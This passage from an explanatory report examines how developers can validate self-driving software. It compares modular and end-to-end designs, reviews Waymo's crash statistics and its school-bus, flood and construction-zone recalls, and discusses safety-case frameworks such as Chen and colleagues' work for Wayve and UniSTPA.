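To measure how much a readable interface worsens driving, engineers could train a modular system, a jointly trained system with readable parts and a single network on the same driving data, with the same sensors. They could then test all three in closed loop on the same situations. The eye-scan team made such a comparison for its two-network design and found the same error rate with and without the map. None of the arguments from Waymo, GM, Tesla or Wayve includes an equivalent test. Agarwal rates modular designs as easy to validate but poor at adapting, and single networks as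 the reverse, but gives no measurements. Both ratings are plausible, but a developer can't use them to determine whether readable outputs would double a car's error rate or leave it unchanged.

### Does the planner use what engineers can read?

The second eye-scan network worked only from the tissue map, but the planners in Waymo's and GM's designs receive embeddings as well as readable outputs. A correct list of objects therefore shows only that the car could have used the list.

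For example, a planner might learn to slow down whenever the car ahead brakes, and respond little to pedestrians. Its driving would look right in most recordings, because the car ahead usually brakes for pedestrians too. The object list would show the pedestrian, so an engineer might conclude that the planner had slowed for the pedestrian. The error would only cause harm when no car was ahead. Muñoz warns that end-to-end systems are prone to learning such shortcuts.

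Engineers can investigate by changing one input at a time:

1. Delete the pedestrian from the object list, leave the embeddings unchanged, and see whether the planned path changes.
2. Restore the list, replace the embeddings with those from the same scene without the pedestrian, and compare again.

If the path changes only when the embeddings do, the list doesn't explain the decision. This result may be misleading, because the planner was never trained on such contradictory inputs and might react to the contradiction itself. So engineers can also search ordinary recordings for plans that conflict with the list, such as accelerating towards a listed pedestrian.

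Readable outputs are more useful for checking a decision than for explaining it. A guardrail can reject a path that runs through a pedestrian listed in those outputs, whatever information the planner used.

Designs also differ in how much of their intermediate output people can interpret. Yoshida reports that when an audience member asked Pillin how interpretable the interfaces in Bosch's jointly trained system are, he gave no clear answer. Koopman said that people need a way to "wiretap" the middle of such a system, and that no company had explained in detail how it would provide one.

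### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo's taxis have now driven far enough to provide strong evidence about injuries. Waymo (2026) reports that they covered 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The figures in its announcement imply roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025.

The evidence about deaths is weaker. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for showing that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the American average, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. Waymo's announcement combines deaths with serious injuries and gives no separate rate for deaths. The national average also includes rural roads and motorways, whereas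 Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets.

Other researchers have also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, studied crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an earlier study of insurance claims.

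| Evidence | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo | 270 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

In the insurance study, Waymo's advantage was almost as large when the researchers compared its cars with recent human-driven cars that have modern driver assistance. The reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for injury.

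Injury comparisons favour driverless taxis partly because the taxis are often empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes. In the more serious crashes that Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those with a driverless car and 66% of those with human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, someone was hurt in 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven crashes. These figures cover only injuries once a crash has happened, so they don't explain why Waymo's cars also crash less often.

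Jang's main comparison doesn't use mileage data, so it covers every company that reports automated-vehicle crashes to the federal government. A smaller share of driverless crashes than of crashes with human drivers involved only one vehicle or a turn across another vehicle's path. In more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit them. These proportions don't measure how often driverless cars crash.

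The federal records also have weaknesses. Companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions, and it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which data on the point of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle. Towing is also a poor measure of damage, because companies may tow a car that can't resume driving itself even after a minor crash.

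### Why crash rates don't reveal the better design

Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in more than the structure of their software. They use lidar and radar as well as cameras, rely on detailed maps and can ask remote staff for help. Waymo itself attributes much of its cars' performance to the sensors and maps. So even if Waymo's crash rate were far lower than Tesla's, nobody could tell from the two rates how much of the difference came from splitting the software into separate parts.

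Outsiders can't make even that crude comparison because, according to IIHS, only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate crash rates. Jang's comparison can't be used to compare the designs either, because Waymo's cars had 79% of the driverless crashes, even with a broad definition of "driverless".

Comparing Waymo with its own past is also difficult, because the IIHS data end in 2024, a year before Waymo described its present design. Much of the fleet's mileage is recent. The total rose by nearly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, about as many as the IIHS study covered in four years. Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo car rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that it would be suspect to claim the old safety data still applied.

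Location also matters a great deal. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. A company that launched a new design in an easier city could mistake the effect of the city for an effect of the design.

An experiment could avoid these problems. Waymo could put two versions of its software in identical cars and assign the cars at random to the same streets. At its present rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, each version would need to drive about 70 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% reduction in injury crashes. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 500 million miles per version, or about five years with the spring 2026 fleet divided equally between them.

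### The school-bus recall

A low crash rate can also hide a fault that rarely causes a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that its cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on before the signals ended. Waymo carried out the recall by updating the cars' software. The National Transportation Safety Board says the recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

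Waymo said it had finished updating the cars in November 2025, but the problem continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent remote staff a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a remote worker in Michigan wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

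The car had stopped correctly and asked the right question, so a test that ended there would have found nothing wrong. The mistake came from a person's answer, which the car treated as more reliable than it was. The validation layer is supposed to check trajectories against traffic laws, but if it accepted the same answer, it would have found no violation. To catch the mistake, it would have had to check the lights and stop arm itself.

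The recorded question and answer made this failure easy to locate, but they don't explain all the others. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November because most of the violations had happened after the update. The agency wants to know what caused the violations and whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo says it has improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, which shows the value of evidence from outside the company.

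Two other recalls in 2026 concern how Waymo's cars behave in unusual conditions. On faster roads, a car could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A test of flood detection alone would have missed this fault, because the car detected the water but responded wrongly. In the other recall, NHTSA reports that cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy, which removed the hazard by narrowing the operational design domain. A company can restrict where its cars drive whether its software has one part or many.

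### Dividing the argument instead of the network

Developers can divide the argument that a car is safe into parts even if they can't divide its driving network. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) does this for Wayve's AV2.0, a single network that performs the whole driving task. Most of the researchers work at the University of Warwick, and one works at Wayve.

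They start with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replace it with a more specific one, that the vehicle meets all its requirements. A separate claim states that those requirements are complete and correct. They then divide the argument in three steps:

1. They separate development into three phases: setting requirements, verification and validation, and monitoring after release.
2. They divide these phases into 15 stages, such as analysing requirements, designing tests and handling incidents.
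3. For each stage, they examine the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and ask how well the developer has checked each of these.

Each stage has ten parts, five factors and a check on each, so the complete argument has at least 150. The materials include the requirements, training data and test results. Chen and colleagues provide spreadsheets to keep track of it all.

This structure can expose missing work. It requires someone to update the requirements when the design changes, which might have revealed that Boeing's documents no longer described MCAS correctly. It also requires evidence that the testers are suitable, and a plan for monitoring the car after release.

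The published examples cover three of the framework's 15 worksheets. One is about the people who carry out verification and validation, and its evidence is their CVs and a check of their qualifications. Another is about monitoring after release, and its evidence is documented methods and audit reports. The third is about the requirements phase, and its evidence includes reviews of the requirements and a score for the quality of the data. None of the examples gives a result from driving the car. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their current qualitative measures are not enough to support complex evidence, and they want to develop numerical ones.

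Even with all 150 parts complete, a carefully developed car might not drive safely. A qualified tester could follow an approved method and still not think to test for a child stepping out from behind a bus. Filling in the driving results would help, but for an undivided network those results apply to the car as a whole, so detecting rare failures would take as many miles as before.

If Wayve retrained its network, the driving tests would apply only to the old network. The staff's CVs and most of the audit reports would remain valid, but they provide the least information about how the new network drives.

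*UniSTPA* (2025) applies Leveson's hazard analysis to an end-to-end driving system, including the decisions engineers make while training and configuring it. For example, engineers might reward fast cruising so strongly that the car merges less safely from a ramp, or set safety limits so loosely that the system operates in unsuitable conditions. An analyst can turn each of these dangerous decisions into a test, such as checking how the car merges after engineers change the training goals. These tests don't require knowing what happens inside the network, but they cover only the hazards the analyst has identified. *UniSTPA* therefore adds a safety monitor that exchanges information with perception and other functions while the car is driving. This monitor requires some intermediate outputs that a fully undivided network lacks.
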